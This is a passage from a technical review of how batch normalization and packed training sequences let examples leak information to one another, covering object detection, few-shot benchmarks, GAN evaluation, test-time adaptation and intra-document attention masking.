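Here μ and σ are running averages over many batches. Substituting r and d gives x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, so the current batch's statistics cancel out. The gradient calculation treats r and d as constants but still includes the effect of x on μ_B and σ_B, which prevents the runaway growth that occurs when training ignores those terms. Ioffe used plain BN for the first 5,000 steps and limited r and d, so the cancellation was not always exact. This network reached 78.5% with paired batches, the same as with random ones.

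### Regions of one photograph

Batches in object detection are correlated, though not by design. Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, first proposes regions of a photograph that may contain an object. A second stage, the head, then processes each region as a separate example, classifying it and refining its outline. If a GPU holds one photograph, all the regions in the head's batch come from that photograph, and many of them overlap or show the same object.

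The usual heads have no BN, so Wu and Johnson added it. They trained every version on 16 photographs per step and measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and locating them accurately. "Own image" in the table means that at test time BN used the statistics of the regions in each test photograph.

| Normalization in the head | Photos per GPU | Statistics at test time | Boxes | Outlines |
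|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN on each GPU | 1 | population | 30.7 | 27.9 |
| BN on each GPU | 1 | own image | 41.5 | 37.0 |
| BN on each GPU | 2 | population | 40.1 | 36.2 |
| BN, regions shuffled among GPUs | 1 | population | 41.7 | 37.7 |
| BN, statistics pooled over GPUs | – | population | 41.7 | 37.7 |
| Group normalization | 2 | – | 41.4 | 37.7 |
| None | 2 | – | 41.1 | 36.9 |

Shuffling the regions raised the box score by 11 points. With the same layers, test procedure and 16 photographs, the detector performed well or badly depending on which regions BN normalized together. Wu and Johnson conclude that regions from one photograph carry useful information about each other and that the head had learned to rely on this information.

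The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than MoCo's shuffling does. In MoCo, every GPU held a random sample both before and after shuffling. Here, shuffling breaks the link between regions of one photograph, but it also makes an unrepresentative batch representative. Unrepresentative batches can ruin a BN network without any leak, as happened in surgical phase recognition. The 41.5 in the second row also fits both explanations, because using the photograph's own statistics restores the leak and removes the mismatch between training and testing. If the leak had been very informative, one might expect that detector to beat the 41.7 of the versions without it, but it did not. A test with batch statistics from regions of unrelated photographs, like the classifier's test with random batches, would help separate the two causes.

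For the case in the second row, Wu and Johnson consider batch statistics legitimate because every region in the batch comes from the one photograph the detector received. Regions influence one another only within that photograph. Whether this influence is a fault depends on whether the user regards a region or the whole photograph as one input.

### Batch normalization in newer models

Many recent vision models are transformers, which use layer normalization, so the main network no longer mixes examples. But the small networks attached to them still use BN. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to predict the representation of the next video frame from the current frames and an action. They put BN in the projector and say this is necessary because the transformer's final layer normalization interferes with the part of the training error that prevents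 collapse. *H-JEPA* (2026), which plans at several time scales, and *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) use the same kind of projector. λ-JEPA uses batches of 128 images split over two GPUs, with six views of each image.

A leak is therefore still possible. The predictor in LeWorldModel masks later frames from its attention but not from BN, so later frames of a recording could still affect earlier ones, as in the surgical networks. Maes and colleagues do not report a leak, and nobody appears to have published a test for one in these newer models.

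BN's other fault, the gap between training mode and evaluation mode, has already caused trouble there. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an independent attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel. In three of four training runs, the error on held-out data varied by more than its own average and showed no trend over ten epochs. The cause was the projector's BN layer. Its stored variance was about 0.0001, and dividing by the square root of that magnifies small inaccuracies about a hundredfold. Recomputing the population statistics from 100 to 200 training batches made the two modes agree again, and there was no sign that information had leaked between examples.

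These methods also compare examples on purpose, and their training loss explicitly includes the comparison with the rest of the batch that Fetterman and Albrecht believed they had found hidden in BN. LeWorldModel's loss has a term that measures how far the representations in a batch depart from a Gaussian distribution, and this term is large when the network collapses. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) shows that such terms push a network out of collapse with as few as two examples in a batch, whereas the push from contrastive negatives weakens as the batch shrinks.

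## Image benchmarks: scores raised by the other test images

In Ioffe's paired batches, every training image had a partner from its own class. Hajaj and Gillies (2018), in *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, tried the opposite, using "balanced" batches that each hold exactly one image from each class. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten classes, so a balanced batch has ten images.

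Hajaj and Gillies trained networks of 20 and 44 layers on balanced batches and tested each network in two ways. In the standard test, BN used population statistics and the network classified each image by itself. In the other test, they also arranged the test images in balanced batches, and BN used the statistics of each batch. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified.

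| Training batches | Test | 20 layers | 44 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | single images | 4.45% | 3.89% |
| Balanced | single images | 4.47% | 3.90% |
| Balanced | balanced batches | 0.97% | 0.69% |

Balanced training made no difference in the standard test, but the same trained networks made about 80% fewer errors on the same images when the test batches were balanced.

Nobody could get this result on unlabelled images, because Hajaj and Gillies needed the test labels to build the test batches. They acknowledge this, call the improvement "conditional" and do not claim a record. They wanted to find out what a network can learn from how its batches are put together.

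### Classification by elimination

One experiment tested how the network used its batch. It started with ten test images, one from each class, that the network recognized with high confidence. An image that the network had misclassified then replaced each of the ten in turn. Each time, the network assigned this image to the class of the one it had replaced, so the same image received ten different labels depending only on the other images in the batch.

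An image that the network classified confidently kept its correct label in all ten positions. When Hajaj and Gillies replaced two images at a time with two misclassified ones, the network gave the new images labels from the two missing classes, though sometimes it gave both the same label. They infer that if the network classifies m images confidently in a balanced batch of n, it restricts the other n − m images to the remaining n − m classes.

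A small calculation shows how batch statistics can support this kind of elimination. Suppose one channel responds to cats and another to dogs, with a value of 1 for a clear example and 0 for any other animal. A blurred image scores 0.3 in both. Its batch of ten contains a clear dog but no other cat. In the dog channel, the mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so the blurred image's normalized value is about 0.56. In the cat channel, where only the blurred image scores above 0, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so its normalized value is 3. Later layers therefore receive strong evidence for a cat. With population statistics (a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both channels), the image's normalized value would be 0.67 in each, which favors neither animal.

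In this example, BN does some of the elimination without any special training. Hajaj and Gillies attribute the effect to training on balanced batches, but they don't report how a network trained on random batches performs on balanced test batches, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on the training.

Training on paired classes had made Ioffe's and Wu and Johnson's classifiers do much worse on the standard test. Balanced training did no harm. A likely reason is that the network can use elimination only after it has recognized most of the batch from the images themselves, so it still has to learn to recognize them.

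### Why more classes mean a smaller gain

Hajaj and Gillies repeated the experiment on three sets of ImageNet classes. The last column below is the error on single images multiplied by the batch size, which gives the average number of images per batch that the network would get wrong without information from the other images.

| Classes, and images per batch | Error, single images | Error, balanced batches | Reduction | Images per batch that need help |
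|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.90% | 1.10% | 81% | 0.6 |
| 50 | 7.34% | 3.32% | 54% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10.14% | 6.74% | 33% | 10.1 |

Hajaj and Gillies expect the advantage to disappear as the number of classes grows. With 10 classes, a batch usually has at most one doubtful image, whose class can be found by elimination. With 100 classes, about ten images are doubtful and about ten classes remain, so elimination only narrows the choice. A single image also shifts the mean of a large batch less.

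Spreading the different crops of each test image over different batches reduced the errors further, to 0.2%, 2.04% and 5.5%. The paper suggests that a batch sometimes contains two similar-looking images from different classes, which can lead the network to misclassify them, and that spreading the crops keeps one such batch from affecting every crop of an image.

They also tried building roughly balanced batches without the labels, using the network's own predictions. They classified the images again, rebuilt the batches from the new predictions and repeated this 20 times. The error hardly changed. Only the misclassified images could be corrected, and these went into the batches under the wrong class. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, the cat takes the dog's place in a batch whose other images mostly belong to other classes, which reinforces the wrong label.

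### Few-shot learning

Test batches with a similar structure were already in use in few-shot learning, where they affected published comparisons between methods. A few-shot model receives a new task with a handful of labelled images, the context set, and has to classify further images, the target set. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, there are five classes with one labelled image each. Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TASKNORM*, distinguish two kinds of prediction. With D for the context set and x_1, …, x_m for the target images, a non-transductive model computes

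p(y_i | x_i, D)

and a transductive model computes

p(y_i | x_1, …, x_m, D)

The transductive model also draws on the other test images, though not on their labels.

The best-known few-shot method is MAML (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on the context set produce a good classifier. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) pointed out that MAML's reported results were transductive, because the network classified the target images together and BN used their statistics.

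They tested their own method, Reptile, with and without transduction. In the non-transductive test, BN computed its statistics from the context images and one target image. In the transductive test, the network classified the whole target set at once. Each target set contained one image per class, so it was a balanced batch. The MAML figures in the table come from Finn and colleagues.

| Task | MAML, transductive | Reptile, one target image | Reptile, transductive |
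|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 48.70% | 47.07% | 49.97% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 63.11% | 62.74% | 65.99% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 98.7% | 95.39% | 97.68% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 99.9% | 98.90% | 99.48% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 95.8% | 88.14% | 89.43% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 98.9% | 96.65% | 97.12% |

Reptile scored higher in all six tasks with transduction, that is, when it classified the whole target set together instead of one image at a time. On Mini-ImageNet with five labelled images per class, Reptile without transduction is level with MAML, but it is almost 3 points ahead when both methods use transduction. Nichol and colleagues advised researchers to pay close attention to how they use batch normalization at test time.

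### One test image at a time

Bronskill and colleagues report that many later methods used BN the same way as MAML, and that researchers rarely mentioned in their papers that this use was transductive. They retrained a simplified version of MAML with different normalizers. The three middle columns below are for the same transductive network, given the target images all together, one at a time, or one class at a time.

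| Task | Population statistics | Transductive, all together | Transductive, one image | Transductive, one class | TaskNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 20.1% | 98.4% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 94.4% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 20.0% | 99.2% | 22.0% | 23.2% | 98.6% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 5.0% | 90.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 90.0% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 5.0% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 96.3% |
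| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 20.1% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 20.2% | 59.7% | 30.3% | 27.2% | 58.7% |

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 20% in a 5-way task and 5% in a 20-way task. The transductive network scored far above these levels when it received the whole target set together, but close to them in most tasks when it received the images separately. A model with a published accuracy of 98% would therefore have been little better than guessing for a user who wanted to classify a single photograph.

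Ordinary BN with population statistics scored at chance in every task, so it is not an alternative here. Bronskill and colleagues explain that population statistics average over all the training tasks, while the images in a new task resemble each other and have their own statistics.

They therefore designed TaskNorm, which takes a task's statistics from its labelled images. For each layer, it uses the mean

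μ = α · μ_D + (1 − α) · μ_i

where μ_D is the mean over the context set and μ_i comes from the target image alone. It combines the variances in a similar way. The network learns how α should depend on the size of the context set. With more than about 25 labelled images, α is close to 1 and the context set supplies nearly everything. No target image affects another, so the accuracy is the same however the images arrive.

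When a batch contains one image, BN computes its statistics from that image alone. This never happened in training, and it could ruin the predictions even if the network had never learned to use information from the other images in a batch. The collapse with single images therefore does not measure how much information the network had been getting from the other images. A batch with only one class is also unlike the batches used in training.

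The gap between transductive BN and TaskNorm is a better guide. It is 3 to 4 points with 5 images in the context set, about 1 point or less with 20 or 25, and 0.3 points with 100. This suggests that the target images mainly helped BN estimate the statistics of a task with very few labelled images, and that elimination contributed less. Reptile's results fit this less well, because its gain on Mini-ImageNet was about 3 points with one or five labelled images per class. Neither study tried to separate the two effects.

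The benefit also depends on the method. Prototypical networks, which assign each image to the class with the nearest average representation, performed about equally well with most normalizers on Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet, and transductive BN was not the best of them.

On Meta-Dataset, a harder benchmark that Bronskill and colleagues extended to 13 image collections, the transductive advantage disappeared. Context sets there range from 5 to 500 images, and the classes can be unequal in size. With CNAPs, a leading few-shot method of the time, TaskNorm had an average accuracy rank of 2.38 across the collections and transductive BN had 3.92, where 1 is best. When the researchers gave the transductive model one image at a time, its accuracy on the 13 collections ranged from 5% to 17%, compared with 41% to 92% on whole target sets.

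Some transductive methods are openly designed to learn from the target set. Bronskill and colleagues object that transductive methods have more information than the methods they are compared with and may fail when the mix of classes changes. They ask researchers to label such methods as transductive, but do not want to ban them.

### Image generators

In image generation, batch statistics have made scores hard to reproduce. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, alongside a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. DCGAN, an influential early design, contained batch normalization (BN) and still used batch statistics when it produced its final images, so each image depended on the random numbers used for the others in its batch.

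*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes how batch normalization makes the output for one example depend on the other examples in its batch. It proposes virtual batch normalization, in which the generator normalizes each example using statistics from that example and from a reference batch chosen once before training. The method takes a lot of computation because the reference batch also has to go through the network.

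*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the generator BigGAN, calls DCGAN's practice technically valid. But the practice makes results depend on the size of the test batch and the number of devices that share it, and changing the batch size drastically affected BigGAN's performance. The paper instead proposes "standing statistics", in which the generator runs about 100 times on batches of random numbers and stores the combined means and variances. Each image then depends only on its own random numbers.

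*StudioGAN* (2022), a software library and benchmark for GANs, compares the options on trained BigGAN models using two standard measures. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognizes the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is lower when the images are statistically similar to real ones.

| Statistics used by BN | CIFAR-10: Inception Score | CIFAR-10: FID | ImageNet: Inception Score | ImageNet: FID |
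|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running averages from training | 9.92 | 4.65 | 100.69 | 10.23 |
| Current batch | 9.93 | 4.12 | 87.62 | 10.86 |
| Standing statistics | 9.96 | 4.16 | 98.51 | 8.54 |

Batch statistics gave the best FID on CIFAR-10 by a small margin and the worst scores of the three methods on ImageNet, so they do not consistently improve or worsen results. The other inputs in the batch are random numbers and contain no answers the generator could use. But a reader who doesn't know the batch size cannot tell whether a difference in scores between two published generators comes from the generators themselves. StudioGAN recommends standing statistics for this reason.

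Such differences can be hard to trace. The paper on SAGAN, a generator that adds attention layers, reported an Inception Score of 51.43 and an FID of 18.28 on ImageNet. StudioGAN's version had an Inception Score of 19.16 and an FID of 51.82, even though the library came close to the published results for a nearly identical generator without attention. StudioGAN's developers could not identify the cause, so the choice of statistics is only one of several possible explanations.

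Some generators with BN are less sensitive. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) compares several ways of setting the BN statistics for a newer model and concludes that the model does not strictly need a separate calibration step.

Testing in training mode can also change the model. In libraries such as PyTorch, every pass in training mode updates the stored running averages, even if the weights don't change. If those passes use test images, the averages will contain information about the test set. Wu and Johnson found public code that did this, "either accidentally or intentionally".

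### When evaluation mode hides a good result

Population statistics can cause the opposite error and make a good model look bad. Wu and Johnson trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with BN normalizing only two images at a time. Its error was 35.5% with the usual running averages and 32.0% with more careful estimates of the population statistics. Using batch statistics at test time lowered it by about another 6.5 points. They drew the test batches at random, so the second image in each pair gave no information about the first. The gain therefore came from normalizing the same way in testing as in training and involved no leak.

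The attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, in which a BN layer's tiny stored variance distorted the held-out error, is an extreme case. Its author, Joyjeet Singh, spent a week believing that three training runs had failed, although the training error in the same log file was steady or falling in all of them. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh separates the possible causes by scoring one fixed model in both BN modes and on both sets of clips. For the best of the runs, the errors were:

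| | Held-out clips | Training clips |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation mode | 4.60 | 4.55 |
| Training mode | 0.0151 | 0.0149 |

The error differed by a factor of about 300 between training mode and evaluation mode, but not between training clips and held-out clips. This points to the population statistics as the problem, because memorization would have made the error differ between the two sets of clips. Recomputing the statistics lowered the error in evaluation mode to 0.0086, so the good score in training mode did not depend on information from the other held-out clips.

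Singh found that the error occurred only when the stored variance was very small and the weights were still changing. The small variance made BN magnify any inaccuracy in the stored statistics, and the changing weights made those statistics lag behind. In a run where the learning rate happened to fall almost to zero, the gap between the modes closed, then reopened as the rate rose. The training program saved the model with the lowest held-out error as the "best" one, so in that run it saved the model from when the statistics were most accurate, which may not have been the best model.

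The repaired model reached its goal in 47 of 50 navigation tests, compared with 42 of 50 for the model that LeWorldModel's developers released. The difference is too small to establish that the repaired model is better. The released model never had the fault, since its stored variance was 89 times larger and its errors in the two modes differed by only 9%.

### Adapting to new data on purpose

Some researchers deliberately use the statistics of test images. If a network trained on clear photographs later receives foggy ones, or images from a different camera, its population statistics no longer fit. Recomputing them from the test images can restore some of the lost accuracy without any labels. This is the simplest form of test-time adaptation. Many methods also change some of the weights during the test, for example to make the predictions more confident.

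Wu and Johnson measured the benefit with a ResNet-50 and artificially damaged versions of ImageNet. For each kind of damage, they recomputed the population statistics from 1,000 images and tested on the rest.

| Test images | Error with original statistics | Error with recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Altered contrast | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Random noise | 64.4% | 52.5% |
| JPEG compression | 40.4% | 36.7% |
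| Undamaged | 23.4% | 23.8% |

The new statistics prevented between a tenth and a fifth of the errors on damaged images. Errors rose slightly on undamaged images, even though Wu and Johnson had computed the statistics from the same images they tested. They conclude that researchers need to check in each setting whether adaptation helps.

The tests on damaged images were fair because the images that supplied the statistics were not scored. Computing the statistics from the test batch itself is less clearly fair. It is reasonable if the finished system will receive its inputs in similar batches, such as a day's images from one new camera, and if researchers disclose with the published score that the method had access to the whole batch. A score from mixed, evenly balanced batches is a poor guide to how well a system will perform when it has to answer one request at a time.

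### Test streams with related labels

Most tests of these methods have used convenient batches. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three common assumptions: all test images have the same kind of damage, they arrive in batches, and all classes are equally frequent throughout the test. Real data often breaks the last assumption, because successive images from a camera tend to show the same things.

BN works poorly when the images in a batch are related. If they all show dogs, the channel that responds to dogs has a high mean, and BN subtracts that mean, removing the feature that identifies them. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) tests adaptation methods on streams in which neighbouring images are related and may come from several sources. Existing methods perform poorly there, which the paper attributes mainly to the failure of BN. It proposes grouping the incoming images and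 normalizing each group separately. In *Adapt in the Wild*, networks with group or layer normalization adapted more reliably than networks with BN, though they still collapsed in some cases.

Researchers have also begun to build more realistic tests. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a stream by how its source changes over time and how closely neighbouring examples are related. *ADVMEM* (2025) introduces a benchmark of tracklets, short sequences that follow one object through a video.

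*Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) explains how to produce related labels from an ordinary test set. For separate batches, a program picks a few of the K classes at random and fills the batch with images from only those classes. For a continuous stream, it divides the test into time slots and draws each class's share of every slot from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to split a whole into random parts. A large value of the parameter ξ spreads the classes almost evenly across the slots, while a small value concentrates each class in a few of them.

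These programs sort the test images by label, as Hajaj and Gillies did, and a method could use this order to score higher. If it detects that a batch contains only three classes, it can rule out all the others. It deserves credit for this only if real batches are similar. Many cameras produce long runs of images from the same class, though none produces exactly one image of each class.

*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats such runs as legitimate evidence. Its method combines the model's prediction for each example with what the preceding examples make likely, and it improved results on wildlife camera pictures, wearable sensor data and the sentiment of social media posts. An optional check detects when the order carries no information and moves the method back towards the original predictions. The paper recommends using this check when users don't know what kind of stream to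 expect, because it prevents significant losses on data in nearly random order.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, adapt a model to test images that arrive one at a time. Their method derives a fixed target for each class from the original model before the test begins, so it doesn't have to estimate statistics from a batch. On damaged versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it had the highest average accuracy at a batch size of one in all 16 combinations of network, test procedure and image order that they tried. Its predictions can still depend on earlier test images, because the model keeps changing as images arrive and stores one earlier image for each class it has predicted.

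## Sequence packing: unrelated documents in one context

When several randomly chosen texts share a training sequence, attention usually passes little useful information between them because they have little to do with each other. The concern is mainly that irrelevant neighbours will distract the model, whereas in the surgical networks it was that the model would exploit its neighbours. Some developers instead pack related texts together so that the model learns to use one when predicting another.

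### Three documents in one sequence

Suppose a training program packs the first words of a recipe ("Beat eggs"), a football report ("City won again") and a Python script ("import json") into one sequence, and treats each word as one token. The table shows which tokens each token can attend to in a left-to-right model, with and without intra-document masking.

| Place | Token | Without the mask | With the mask | Restarted position |
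|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | eggs | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 3 | City | 1–3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | won | 1–4 | 3–4 | 1 |
| 5 | again | 1–5 | 3–5 | 2 |
| 6 | import | 1–6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | json | 1–7 | 6–7 | 1 |

Without the mask, attention covers 28 pairs of tokens (counting each token with itself). The mask removes the 16 pairs that join different documents and leaves the other 12.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, express the difference as two formulas for the probability of a packed sequence C. Ordinary causal attention gives

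P(C) = Π_i P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where x_1, x_2, … are all the tokens in the sequence. Intra-document masking gives

P(C) = Π_i Π_j P(d_ij | d_i1, …, d_i(j−1))

where d_ij is token j of document i. The second formula is what the model would compute if each document had a sequence to itself.

For each token, the model computes an attention score for every token it might attend to, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask changes the scores before the softmax. *Regret Pre-training* (2026), which describes a training method for packed text, writes φ(i) for the document that contains position i and adds −∞ to the score between positions i and j whenever φ(i) ≠ φ(j). The softmax then gives that pair a weight of exactly zero.

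This mask doesn't remove every link between the documents. A left-to-right model predicts each token from the position before it, so it is still trained to predict "City" at the end of the recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training avoids this by leaving the first token of each document out of the training loss. An attention mask also doesn't affect links outside attention, such as competition for experts in a mixture-of-experts layer.

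### Position numbers and speed

A model also needs to know the order of the tokens. BERT, a language model from 2018, adds a learned vector for each position, so the numbering has to restart with each document. When Krell and colleagues instead numbered the tokens continuously across documents, BERT's accuracy at filling in hidden words stalled at 71.8%, below the 72.1% target.

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which depend only on the distance between two tokens. "Won" comes one step after "City" whether their positions are 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore masked attention between documents but did not restart the position numbering for each one.

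Developers often left out the mask because they expected it to slow training. Zhao and colleagues trace this argument to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, among others, and report that open-source training programs did not commonly use intra-document masking. A simple implementation computes attention scores for the whole sequence and then discards those that cross a document boundary, so the mask only adds work.

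The measured slowdown from masking is small. Krell and colleagues found that the mask and related changes reduced speed by 4.3% to 4.5%, while packing itself roughly doubled speed. Zhao and colleagues measured a 4% reduction. Ding and colleagues noticed no slowdown with FlashAttention2, a fast implementation of attention that can handle each document as a separate block. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) described masks at document boundaries as typical.

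The way training data was packed can also affect how people need to use the model. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that if every training sequence begins with a special start marker, removing the marker at inference makes the attention sink disappear and performance drop.

### Models that read in both directions

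In a left-to-right model, the recipe's tokens cannot attend to the football report because the recipe comes first. The first document in every sequence is therefore processed with nothing before it, like a user's prompt. In a bidirectional model, attention can use all 49 ordered pairs of tokens in the example, 32 of which cross a document boundary, so the recipe is exposed to both of the other texts. Such a model never trains on a document alone unless that document fills the whole sequence.

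When Krell and colleagues packed the training data for BERT, which reads in both directions, without the mask, its error and accuracy became much worse, and longer training did not fix this. With all their adjustments, BERT did about as well as it did without packing. On SQuAD, a reading test that measures word overlap with the correct answer, the smaller version scored 88.3 with packing and 88.5 without, and the larger one scored 90.7 with packing and 90.9 without.

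The failure without a mask may overstate the harm that unmasked packing usually causes. Training began from a standard BERT checkpoint that had probably been trained on separate sequences, so the change to contexts containing unrelated text was sudden. RoBERTa, a similar model, was trained on documents combined with only a separator between them, and its downstream test results fell by an average of 0.35%. Krell and colleagues cite this as evidence that separators are not enough, while Ding and colleagues cite the same model as evidence of "very little performance degradation".

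The question has come up again with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in a flexible order, using the text on both sides. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) converted two left-to-right models, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters, into diffusion models. The converted models divide text into blocks, and each token can use information from its own block and earlier blocks, but not later ones. During training, the block size started at one token, which is ordinary left-to-right processing, rose in steps to 4,096 tokens, and then fell again. At 4,096 tokens, one block spans the whole packed sequence, so without a mask every document could affect every other.

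Bie and colleagues therefore used a document mask throughout this training. They warn that the model could otherwise form false connections between unrelated texts, which would make training unstable. They also report, without giving figures, that the mask mattered more than varying the sequence length or reweighting the training error. *Regret Pre-training*, whose model also sees later text, likewise requires documents to be isolated from one another.

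The main evidence that two-way reading is worse is its greater exposure and BERT's failure. No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical one-way and two-way models, each with and without the mask, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### What the mask changes in left-to-right models

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, varying only the packing and the mask. The tokens came from web pages, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, program code and a question-and-answer site. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average error per token, scoring each test document by itself. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

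| Packing | Mask | Perplexity, 2,048-token sequences | Perplexity, 8,192-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | no | 9.17 | 9.07 |
| Random documents from one source | no | 8.83 | 8.85 |
| Similar documents from one source | no | 8.55 | 8.29 |
| Any | yes | 8.41 | 8.08 |

The mask lowered perplexity by 8% with short sequences and 11% with long ones. The effect was largest for program code, where perplexity fell from 7.50 to 5.01 with long sequences. Packing code only with other code lowered it only to 7.01, so code from an unrelated project seems to harm predictions almost as much as a news article does.

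The masked models also did better on factual questions asked without reference texts. The share of exact answers rose from 10.3% to 11.6% with short sequences and from 8.0% to 11.0% with long ones. The gap might be larger with long sequences because they hold more unrelated documents, but the long-sequence models also received more worked examples in their prompts.

Scoring documents individually favours the masked models, since they trained under those conditions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a mismatch between training and testing, like the one that batch normalization causes when it switches to population statistics. Even so, the unmasked models perform worse for anyone who gives them one text at a time.

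Ding and colleagues found a much smaller effect on perplexity in a larger model, which had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. They were mainly studying a different fault of packing, that it splits many documents. The usual method joins all documents end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths. In their example, with a limit of eight tokens and documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, this cuts three of the five. Their alternative, Best-fit Packing, cuts only documents that are too long to fit, then puts each document or piece into the sequence where it leaves the least space. For web text at a length of 2,048 tokens, it needed only 0.0024% more sequences than the usual method.

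| | Joined and cut, no mask | Joined and cut, mask | Best-fit, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.64 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Reading comprehension | 46.71% | 47.92% | 48.92% |
| Inference between sentences | 49.26% | 50.35% | 52.31% |
| Following the given text | 40.60% | 42.41% | 46.30% |
| Summarization (word-pair overlap) | 12.16 | 11.79 | 13.14 |
| Common sense and facts | 64.38% | 64.77% | 64.84% |

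The mask accounts for the whole improvement in perplexity, but it made summaries slightly worse when the program still split documents. Ding and colleagues do not explain the decline. The mask may leave the model with shorter texts to train on, since it separates a fragment at the start of a sequence from the other text there. But the decline is small, and a second training run might not reproduce it. Four of the five task scores rose with the mask alone, and all five were highest when the documents also stayed whole.

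The perplexity gains in these two studies (1% against 8% to 11%) are hard to reconcile because the models differ in size, data and length of training. A larger model may be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but neither study tested this. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean and English model, also reports a modest gain. In an English comparison, intra-document masking raised the average test score from 43.38% to 44.48%, and the developers adopted it.

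*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) tests more directly whether attention between documents causes the difference between packed and unpacked training. Packed training needed more documents to converge. With attention between documents disabled and the same number of documents per batch, training with two documents per sequence took about as many steps as training without packing, so that attention was the reason packed training needed more documents. The paper attributes this to the richer contexts that other documents provide, though Zhao and colleagues would presumably attribute it to distraction.

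### Packed patient records

*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (October 2026) studies models that read a patient's hospital records as a series of events, such as diagnoses and test results, and predict what happens next. Half of the patients in its main dataset have histories of 338 tokens or fewer, and the training windows hold 2,048, so one window often contains several patients' histories. These histories should clearly be irrelevant to one another.

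Without a mask, tokens just after a boundary attended substantially to the previous patient's tokens. The researchers then trained each version five times and compared the versions' predictions of death, admission to intensive care and readmission.

| Training | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.420 ± 0.017 | 0.844 ± 0.004 |
| Mask | 0.430 ± 0.015 | 0.845 ± 0.004 |
| Mask, patients ordered by length and reweighted | 0.459 ± 0.017 | 0.849 ± 0.008 |

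F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of cases found. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The mask's effect was smaller than the variation between training runs, even though attention had crossed the boundary. Attention to a neighbour therefore does not by itself show that predictions suffer. Changing how much each patient contributes to training made a larger difference, because joining all the histories gives patients with long records far more weight.

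### Packing related documents on purpose

Masking and random packing are both based on the assumption that the previous document doesn't help the model predict the next one. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, instead put similar documents next to each other. In their example, a text that mentions World Cup prize money of $42 million follows one stating that the prize had never exceeded $10 million before 2022. A model that attends to both can predict that the new sum is "the highest so far".

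To do this for 235 million web pages, they represented the start of each page as a vector and found its ten nearest neighbours. A program then built a path through the pages, always moving to a similar page it had not yet used. They cut this path into sequences, which gave the model related texts without repeating any. The comparison models were trained on the same pages in random order, and the largest had 7 billion parameters.

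| Test | Random packing | Related packing |
|---|---|---|
| Classification from examples in the prompt | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved texts | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved texts | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 48.0 |

The gains appeared on tasks where the model has to use text in its context. Recall of facts from memory did not improve, which fits the claim that packing related documents together teaches a model to use its context. Packing each page with its nearest neighbours, even when that meant repeating popular pages, gave lower scores than random packing on most of these tests.

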